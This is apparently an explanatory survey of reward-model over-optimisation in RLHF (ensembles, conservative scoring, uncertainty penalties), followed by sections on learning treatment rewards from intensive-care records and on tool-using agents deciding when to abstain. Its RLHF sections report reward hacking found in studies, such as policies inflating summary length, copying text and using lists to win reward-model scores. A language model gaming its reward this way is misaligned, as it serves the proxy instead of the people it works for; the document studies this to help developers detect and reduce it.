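The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original model's, and $\eta$ is the penalty's weight. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of roughly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for $n = 64$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. Researchers use the KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize for a high score.

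The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer's probability relative to a correctly scored one is multiplied by $e^{2/\eta}$. This factor is about 7 when $\eta$ is 1, 55 when it is 0.5 and 22,000 when it is 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the true reward lost to such errors, in which the errors appear inside the same exponential.

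Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy score past the point where this improves the answers, so the score keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a hack that the reward model scores above every genuine answer. Best-of-$n$ sampling then returns a hack for 1% of prompts when $n$ is 10, 63% when it is 1,000, and practically all when it is 12,500. At small $n$, extra samples mostly add better genuine answers, so quality rises before it falls.

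### A gold model in place of people

Researchers can't see the true reward fall unless they can measure it, and paying people to judge millions of answers is too expensive. Leo Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learn from the labels, and the language model optimises the proxy score. The gold model then scores the language model's answers. They found that larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it.

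Coste, Anwar and colleagues used this design to test ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the language model had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble usually contained five proxies trained on the same data, with different random seeds for the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data. In some tests they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

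They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score in the ensemble, so one member's low score is enough to reject a bad answer. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts a multiple of the variance among the members' scores from their mean score. Because UWO subtracts the penalty, it avoids the reversal that negative values cause in Singha's discounting formula.

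The best-of-n results, with $n$ up to 12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters, were:

| Labels | Largest gain over a single reward model | Over-optimisation with the mean | Over-optimisation with WCO or UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 30% | No | No |
| 25% flipped | About 75% | Yes | No |

The paper's summary gives the larger gain as "up to 70%". Either figure depends on where zero is set, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. A rise from 1.0 to 1.7 is a gain of 70%, but adding 1 to every score makes it a rise from 2.0 to 2.7, or 35%. The comparison is also with single reward models at the largest $n$, where over-optimisation has already lowered their results. A developer who stopped at the best $n$ for a single model would gain less from switching to an ensemble.

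With correct labels, all three rules avoided over-optimisation and gave gains of up to about 30%. Averaging alone can therefore explain much of the benefit, since it cancels some of the individual models' errors without estimating uncertainty. Penalising disagreement mattered more when the labels were noisy. During PPO training with flipped labels, the variance among the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimised the mean, but only about 20% when it optimised UWO. Plain averaging had let the model move towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

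Neither conservative rule fully prevented over-optimisation in PPO without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which made the results significantly worse. An ensemble therefore lets developers move the model further from its starting point before over-optimisation sets in. Ensembles of four and five members usually did about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

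### Hacks that every model likes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preference data from real people. They tested reward models on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a document (XSum/NLI). For the last task, the reward models learned from judgements of whether one text supports another rather than from comparisons.

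The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run.

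On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones matched human preferences on 71.4% of TL;DR comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time, on both TL;DR and Helpfulness. Similar accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how two reward models will behave when they are used to search for answers with extreme scores.

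Eisenstein and colleagues then measured how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model, as judged by a still larger T5 reward model. In best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, the win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from different runs. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean changed little, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules. These two conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR. As in the gold-model tests with correct labels, most of the gain came from averaging.

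Reinforcement learning changed the language model's outputs much more than best-of-n sampling did, and the T5 judge's scores sometimes fell while the training objective rose. These declines were most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs. More of them appeared when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. The T5 judge had learned from the same data as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors.

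Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the answers with the original preference data and identified five hacks that ensembles didn't prevent:

| Task | What changed during training | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | More answers in list format | About 50% of answers, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| TL;DR | Longer summaries | About twice as long |
| TL;DR | More copying from the post | Longest shared sequence of characters about doubled |
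| XSum/NLI | Shorter summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| XSum/NLI | Fewer summaries containing numbers | Share fell rapidly |

These changes exploit weak or irrelevant patterns. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A short summary without numbers contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so a reward model for factual consistency scores it highly even if it leaves out what the reader needs.

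The ensembles in this part of the study averaged their members' scores, so the experiment didn't directly test whether a conservative rule would have resisted the same hacks. But if every member scores a hack highly, the hack's lowest score is also high and its scores vary little.

### When caution helps the hack

Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same prompt. The last column subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, a rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tested:

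| Answer | Scores | Mean | WCO | UWO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack that fools one model | 2.0, 3.0, 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Hack that fools all three | 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.10 | 4.0 |
| Good but unusual answer | 2.5, 4.0, 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

Ranking answers by mean score selects the hack that exploits only one reward model. All three conservative rules avoid that hack but select the one that exploits every model. This second hack has a mean score of 4.1, against 4.0 for the good answer. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the scores to 4.0 and 2.5, which widens the hack's lead from 0.1 to 1.5.

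The good answer loses because the models were trained on few answers like it and give different estimates of its value. The strong Breakout policy had a low bound for a similar reason.

No choice of $\lambda$ helps here, because the shared hack already scores higher than the good answer at $\lambda = 0$ and a larger $\lambda$ widens the gap. More training runs of the same kind wouldn't help either if they all produced models that overrate this hack. A person who recognised the hack could compare it with the good answer and add the result to the training data, much as the two extra rankings fixed the Breakout bounds.

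### Why the two results differ

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the reward models' errors are independent and average out to zero, optimising the mean of $n$ models approaches the best achievable true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the models share a bias, the language model instead approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward.

For example, suppose each model's error has a shared part of 1 point and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the shared error stays at 1 point. The disagreement among the models reflects only the independent part, so a rule based on disagreement can't correct for the shared error. The theorem covers only averaging, and the researchers didn't test ensembles experimentally.

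The two sets of experiments probably contained different mixtures of these errors. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the flips didn't systematically favour long answers or lists. People's judgements can lean in one direction, as with the slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on them can learn and exaggerate the same tendency. The ensembles in the gold-model study also shared one pretrained model, an arrangement Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective. They still worked well, which suggests that independent errors caused much of the over-optimisation in those tests.

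The scoring method also matters, because the gold-model design defines a good response as one the gold model scores highly. The gold model was itself trained on human preferences, so if it overrates long answers, a language model that learns to write them will appear to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues found the reward hacks they reported by measuring length, format and copying directly.

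A difference in search effort can't explain the disagreement about best-of-n sampling. Coste and colleagues searched through up to 12,500 answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64. In reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, roughly to convergence, at each setting of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues tracked scores during training. A model can look safe at a given KL divergence because training has not yet reached the highest-reward answers available at that divergence.

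The two papers' results are also more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, ensembles outperformed single reward models, but an ensemble alone did not reliably prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

### How strong the penalty should be

The three rules of Coste and colleagues are special cases of one formula, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the less favourable reward models but pays a KL penalty for doing so. If this penalty has the same weight $\eta$ as the penalty on the language model, the resulting score is

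$$\tilde r = -\eta\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\eta}\right)$$

When $\eta$ is very large, the adversary has almost no effect and $\tilde r$ is the mean. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, as in WCO. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\eta$, which is UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\eta)$, so developers would not need to tune $\lambda$ separately.

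This default can be far too strong. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50. They found 0.5 best for best-of-n sampling and used 0.1 when measuring variance during PPO. For the good but unusual answer in the table, the default would subtract 75 points, while the exact formula gives that answer about 2.5, the lowest score any model gives it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the bell-curve version becomes too pessimistic when $\eta$ is small and can fall below every model's score. UWO also does this in the table, giving the first hack 0.71 although no model scores it below 2.0.

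They also point out that a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of its own disagreement. With $K$ members and normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. A penalty based on five scores can therefore differ a lot between two answers even when the reward models are equally uncertain about both.

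The same paper shows that uncertainty can also make an answer more attractive. If the language model treats high reward as a sign of success and averages the probability of success over all the reward models, the minus signs in the formula become plus signs. With $\eta = 1$, the good but unusual answer then scores 4.6 and beats the shared hack at 4.1, but the hack that fools one model scores 7.1 and beats both. The plus signs therefore favor both good but unusual answers and hacks that fool one model. The derivation doesn't show which are more common, and the paper reports no experiments with language models.

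### Comparing the estimates themselves

Research since 2023 has produced many ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty in reward models with less computation. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four of them: an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adaptations of the whole model, random dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained them on three sets of preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs.

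In this comparison, a prediction counts as confident if the ranges of plausible rewards for the two answers don't overlap. The ranking score rises with confident predictions that are right and falls with those that are wrong. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets.

The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The researchers compared general-purpose Qwen 3 models with versions that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Methods that keep the language model frozen gained most from the preference-trained versions. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

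These results are a reason to start all members from the same strong model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members had different starting points. A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between more accurate members and members whose errors differ. *RewardUQ* doesn't show which is better, because it left out later reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of training. No language model had optimised its answers against these reward models, so the tests provide little evidence about hacks that only such optimisation would produce.

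### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Some newer methods measure how unfamiliar an answer is, so they don't rely on reward models disagreeing about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the internal activations of a reward model on typical answers. The prediction should be accurate for answers like those in its training data and less accurate for strange ones. If $T(x,y)$ is the reward model's internal state and $P(x,y)$ is the prediction, the penalised score is

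$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

They tested it by generating 512 answers to each question with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The small network had learned only from the Llama model's answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct:

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
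|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The 9.6-point gain on GSM8K comes mostly from avoiding a decline, since the reward model alone had reached 79.3% when it had fewer answers to choose from. Adding the reward model to the penalty improved accuracy on GSM8K by less than a point. It made results worse on the two harder tests, where picking the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all.

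The penalty works when typical answers are usually better than strange ones. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer was penalised partly because it didn't follow the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting answers in the right format, which wouldn't help with a harmful answer that was fluent and well formatted.

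The predictor's design also affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the reward model's internal state with the output of a random network, accuracy at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, while the original version reached 81.0% in the same set of tests. More powerful predictors did slightly worse than lightweight ones because they could also predict strange answers well.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply a similar idea during reinforcement learning. They estimate how probable each next token would be in the reward model's training data. An answer is unsupported if any of its tokens has an estimated probability of zero. On answers that a language model produced during training, their proxy reward model agreed with a gold model in 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers, but only 58.10%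 of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

Their method, BSPO, gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the estimates for other tokens alone:

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $s'$ is $s$ followed by $a$, $a'$ is the token after that, and $b$ is the estimated probability in the training data. A KL penalty discourages any move away from the original language model, even towards answers that the reward model can score accurately, whereas BSPO lets the language model move freely within the familiar region. Dai and colleagues prove that the model keeps improving within this region until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They also report that BSPO prevented over-optimisation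 better than the methods they compared it with.

The proof concerns the learned reward, so it doesn't rule out hacks made of familiar tokens. About 8% of the answers in the Helpfulness data were in list format, so a language model could probably produce lists for half of all prompts without using an unsupported token. In practice, the method also needs a probability cut-off above zero, because a neural network gives almost every token at least a tiny probability.

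### One model with averaged weights

Running five reward models for every answer takes about five times as much computation as running one. Weight-averaged reward models, or WARM, avoid this by averaging the networks' parameters instead of their scores:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single network that outputs one score. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this score is the same as the average of the models' outputs. In the example with three answers, such a model would give the highest score to the hack that exploits one reward model. For deep networks, the two methods can give different scores.

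Weight averaging also discards the disagreement among the models, as Hahami and colleagues note, so developers can't use that disagreement to calculate a penalty. It can make a reward model more robust, but it doesn't show developers when the model is unsure. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, research on weight averaging had used only models from one pretraining run, not the more diverse ensembles built from several runs.

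In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared WARM, the mean, WCO, UWO and a method of their own. Their method copies parts of a language model into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data and then merges them into one network. In PPO training with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, it generally achieved higher gold scores than the alternatives when four or six of the seven optional experts were active for each token. The gold scores still declined after peaking.

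The evidence is fairly weak because the baseline was poor. The ordinary reward model matched human judgments on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance, while the ensembles reached about 55% and the merged model up to 57.6%. The gold model used as the judge was larger but was trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking with a judge trained on the same data than with an independent one.

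Google nevertheless used weight-averaged reward models to help train Gemma 3, a family of models with downloadable weights, according to its 2025 technical report. This suggests that a large developer found the method practical. It isn't an example of risk-averse planning, because averaging produces one score with no penalty for uncertainty.

### Answer quality and harm

The experiments described here measured gold scores, win rates, agreement with preferences, and correct answers to test questions, but none measured harm to people who used the resulting models. All of these measures can improve while rare, serious failures become more common. Suppose a change to the reward model improves every ordinary answer by 0.1 points but causes a dangerous answer, scoring −100, once in 10,000 prompts. The average still rises by about 0.09. A test with 1,000 prompts, the number that Coste and colleagues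 used for best-of-n sampling, would have a 90% chance of containing no dangerous answer.

A developer could measure the effect on harm by training two versions of a model that differ only in the penalty for disagreement, and assigning users to them at random. Reviewers who didn't know which version had written an answer would count the harmful ones. If the penalty halved the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the reviewers would need roughly half a million answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing that many would take a lot of work, but a widely used chatbot produces them very quickly.

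## Treatment decisions learned from intensive-care records

A hospital can't let a half-trained program try out treatments on patients, so the program has to learn from records of what clinicians did, and its developers have to judge it from records too. These records contain doses and test results but seldom the reasons for a decision. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension* describes how a programmer might reward a program for raising low blood pressure with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but forget that clinicians also keep the dose low because too much can itself cause shock.

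In intensive care, even a rare mistake can kill a patient. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that limiting average harm may not be enough when a single violation is severe. Zhao would forbid some actions outright, because a program that only faces a large penalty for them can still take them if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used intensive-care records to infer the reward that clinicians had in mind when sedating patients and taking them off ventilators. They assumed that the recorded treatment was close to optimal. They did not estimate a posterior, which would have measured their uncertainty about the reward.

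### Fitting a reward and a policy together

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added an approximate posterior. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks once, side by side, instead of a new policy for every candidate reward. The first outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward in each state. The second outputs $Q(s,a)$, the value of each treatment, which determines the policy. Training maximises the sum, over all recorded steps from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, of

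$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) \;+\; \lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term is large when the policy gives a high probability to what the clinicians did. The second keeps the approximate posterior $q$ close to the prior $p$ unless the data justify a change. The third makes the two networks consistent. If today's treatment has a value of 5, tomorrow's has a value of 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, these values imply a reward of 1.4 today. That is plausible if the first network estimates a reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the third term is very negative, and training has to adjust one of the networks.

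The demonstrations came from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care stays, with one entry per patient per day. In one task the program decided whether to put the patient on a ventilator. In the other it also decided whether to give antibiotics, which makes four options. Chan and van der Schaar measured how often each method chose the same treatment as the clinician in records that it had not seen:

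| Method | Ventilator | Ventilator and antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation, no reward | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Best earlier imitation method | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| AVRIL | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 87.5% | 71.8% |

These figures all measure agreement with clinicians, not patient outcomes. A policy that copied every recorded decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%, and avoiding a fatal mistake would lower its score slightly. The last row tests the reward itself. A policy trained on that reward agreed with clinicians only slightly more often than direct imitation did.

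The learned reward was at least plausible. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below the usual level for intensive care. In a simpler version of the reward, blood pressure had the largest weight.

Chan and van der Schaar designed the policy to reflect the average reward, so the uncertainty played no part in choosing treatments. They left open how to use the posterior to avoid catastrophic failures. They also couldn't check the posterior against the hospital data, because nobody knows the clinicians' true reward. In a small grid world, the standard deviation was correctly highest where the expert had rarely gone.

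In a harder test, Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL in grid worlds and found that its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. They trace this to the second network, which holds a single estimate of the treatment values. The third term ties the reward to that estimate, which makes the posterior too narrow. The result also depends heavily on $\lambda$, with the posterior falling back to the prior when $\lambda$ is too low and shrinking towards a single point when it is too high.

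In the same grid worlds, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the best policy scores 100. The policy that maximised the mean of AVRIL's posterior scored −22, while the one that maximised the CVaR of the worst tenth scored 37. Caution helped a lot, even with a poor posterior. But QVIRL, whose posterior was much more accurate, scored 71 without caution.

### Estimating outcomes under an untried policy

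Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared under one policy from records of treatment under another. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls the clinicians' policy the behavioural policy, $\pi_b$, and the new one the evaluation policy, $\pi_e$. Importance sampling, a common method, gives each recorded patient a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

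A patient's record gets more weight if the new policy would probably have chosen the same treatments and clinicians rarely chose them. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, any patient who received a different one at any point gets a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the method as, in effect, selecting the patients whose treatment happened to match.

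Suppose 1,000 patients each had three treatment decisions, and clinicians chose the new policy's recommended treatment one time in five. About eight patients (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) received the recommended treatment throughout. Each of them has a weight of 125, and the other 992 don't affect the estimate. If seven of the eight survived, the estimated survival rate is 87.5%. That looks better than the 80% survival rate among all 1,000 patients, but the 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight runs from 47% to nearly 100%. If the new policy's true survival rate were also 80%, at least seven of the eight would survive about half the time.

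Weights are rarely equal in practice. Let seven of the eight patients have a weight of 50 and the eighth a weight of 650, because clinicians hardly ever gave that sequence of treatments to someone in the eighth patient's condition. If the one who died is among the seven, the estimated survival rate is 95%. If it is the eighth patient, the estimate is 35%. Researchers summarise the problem as an effective sample size:

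$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is 8 with equal weights and 2.3 with the unequal ones.

The more decisions a policy covers, the fewer patients will have received the treatment it recommends every time. Studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often divide a stay into four-hour steps, so three days contain 18 decisions. If clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended treatment at each step, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive it at all 18. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. One of its estimates used records of 44,894 patients but had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of that number, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight in that estimate was about a quadrillion.

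An obviously bad policy can score well. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat these patients, so nearly all those who died have weights close to zero, and their deaths barely affect the estimate.

Researchers can avoid the extreme weights by training a model to predict outcomes under the new policy, a method called fitted Q evaluation. The method's errors depend on how well the model extrapolates to treatments that few patients received. Doubly robust estimates combine the predictions with weights. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate and treating any disagreement as a finding, but adds that agreement doesn't justify their shared assumptions.

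### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The most important shared assumption is that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Hidden confounding is the failure of this assumption. Consider a group of patients whose records are identical, down to the blood oxygen reading. A quarter of them look exhausted from the effort of breathing. The clinicians can see this, but nobody enters it in the record:

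| Patients | Share | Clinicians ventilate | Deaths if ventilated | Deaths if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | 25% | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Not exhausted | 75% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Ventilation saves one in ten of the exhausted patients and makes no difference to deaths among the others. In the records, 36% of ventilated patients died, compared with 11% of the rest, because the ventilated ones were mostly exhausted. Off-policy evaluation would predict that never ventilating anyone in this group cuts deaths from 18% to 11%, but deaths would actually rise to 20%. The effective sample size would not reveal this error, because 72.5% of the patients went without a ventilator and all of them get equal weight.

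Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't use the deaths, but it also gets the value of ventilation wrong. Clinicians ventilated 27.5% of the group. From this rate, with $\beta = 1$, the formula for demonstrations gives ventilation a value about 1 point below that of leaving the patient alone. The clinicians behaved as if ventilation were worth about 3 points more for exhausted patients and 3 points less for the others, so the inferred value is wrong for every patient. Its standard error is 0.22 with 100 patients and 0.02 with 10,000. As with the robot arm that had no feature for the tilt of the cup, more data reduces the learner's uncertainty without correcting the error. A risk-averse planner using this posterior would assign almost no risk to leaving the exhausted patients without a ventilator.

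*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists two assumptions behind Bayesian reward learning from clinical records: that clinicians' behaviour reflects a coherent reward, and that the records cover enough of their decisions. In this example, the learned reward is wrong even though both assumptions hold.

Copying only the actions that led to success, as some methods described in *Smart Imitator* do, doesn't help either. In the example, clinicians had ventilated 21% of the survivors, so a program that learned only from survivors would recommend ventilation even less often. This kind of confounding might also explain why a policy described in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

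Researchers can adjust for recorded confounders. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation at first differed by 0.055, more than the permitted 0.02. With a reward adjusted for confounding, they differed by 0.007. But closer agreement doesn't rule out unrecorded confounders, since both estimates rely on the same records.

### Sepsis policies from 2026

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for clinicians' opinions in discharge summaries, which describe how a patient's stay went. A language model used the summaries to rate 25,370 intensive-care stays from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). On 150 summaries, its ratings agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Tan and colleagues turned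 the ratings into comparisons between patients and fitted a reward to them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

They then tested whether patients did better when their treatment was closer to the resulting policy. These patients tended to die less often and have more days free of organ support. The link with deaths was about as strong as for a policy trained on survival alone, and the link with days free of organ support was stronger. Both links also appeared, though more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

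Tan and colleagues describe these results as associations, and confounding could produce them. Their policy favoured lighter treatment, and patients who deteriorate receive heavier treatment and also die more often. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for later deterioration. The discharge summaries have a similar problem. The people who wrote them already knew the outcome, and a low rating may reflect severe illness more than poor treatment. The reward was a single network without a posterior, so uncertainty about the reward couldn't change a recommendation.

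*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which uncertainty affects the choice of treatment. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes up to eight combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. A second model, the critic, makes two estimates of each combination's long-term value, and the system is more likely to choose a combination when its two estimates are close. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 otherwise, so the uncertainty is about the effects of treatment, not about what clinicians want.

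For 500 patients whose records the system had not seen, the doubly robust estimate was 0.214 higher for the system than for the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size was low, as it also was for every other policy they tested that differed from the clinicians' estimated behaviour. The interval can still be narrow because the calculation caps extreme weights, relies partly on predicted outcomes, and treats the fitted models as fixed. For 571 patients at a second site, the estimated gain was 0.058, and the interval included zero.

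Pei and colleagues also ran the system without the preference for close estimates. This raised the doubly robust value from 0.881 to 1.022, which is higher than it would be if every patient survived. Fitted Q evaluation hardly changed, at 0.685 with the preference and 0.678 without it. Pei and colleagues conclude that the preference made the evaluation more stable but was not a separate source of benefit. They say the system would need to be tested prospectively on new patients before any clinical use.

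### What a bedside trial would have to measure

A PubMed search found no bedside trials of treatment policies whose rewards were learned from clinicians, but it didn't cover trial registries. Zhao's review also describes a field of mostly retrospective studies, though it cites tests of reinforcement learning on people, including one in which the system controlled anaesthesia in volunteers.

Zhao suggests running a system silently before a trial, so that it makes recommendations on live data but nobody acts on them. This would show how often the system's uncertainty is high and whether clinicians do something different in those cases, but not whether patients benefit.

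A trial could randomly assign patients to usual care, to recommendations from a learned policy, or to the same policy with deferral, which hands the decision to the clinician when the system is highly uncertain. Only a comparison of the last two groups would isolate the effect of deferring under uncertainty. The main outcomes would be deaths, organ failure and serious harm from treatment. The trial would need about 6,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. The researchers would also have to count delays caused by deferral and confident recommendations that a clinician judged dangerous.

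*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ventilator system that updates its model of each clinician's preferences from the settings the clinician finally accepts. If a busy clinician accepts a suggestion without much thought, such a system would count it as a preference and make similar suggestions more often. A trial should therefore also record what clinicians intended before they saw the recommendation, and why they overrode it. A reason such as "patient exhausted" would supply the information missing from the old records.

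## Language-model agents that use tools

A language model with access to tools usually carries out its own decisions, unlike a treatment program that recommends a dose and leaves a clinician to decide whether to give it. The model sends a command to other software, such as an email program or a booking system, reads the result, and repeats this until it determines that the task is finished. Some commands can't be undone, so it matters whether the agent refrains from acting when it is uncertain what the user wants.

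Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old invoices. During training, several reward models might have disagreed about deleting files without asking, and the developer might have penalised that disagreement. While working, the agent might write that it is 60% sure "old" means more than seven years. It then has to delete the files, ask the user, or stop. The 60% need not reflect the reward models' disagreement, because those models shape the agent during training but usually play no part afterwards. The agent can also express doubt and still delete the files.

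### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents can decide when to act and when to abstain. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes (simulated software environments), and the tasks in each pair differ in only one respect. In one task, for example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but the official register lists 2025. The agent should point out the conflict instead of writing the briefing. In the matching task there is no conflict, so the agent should go ahead.

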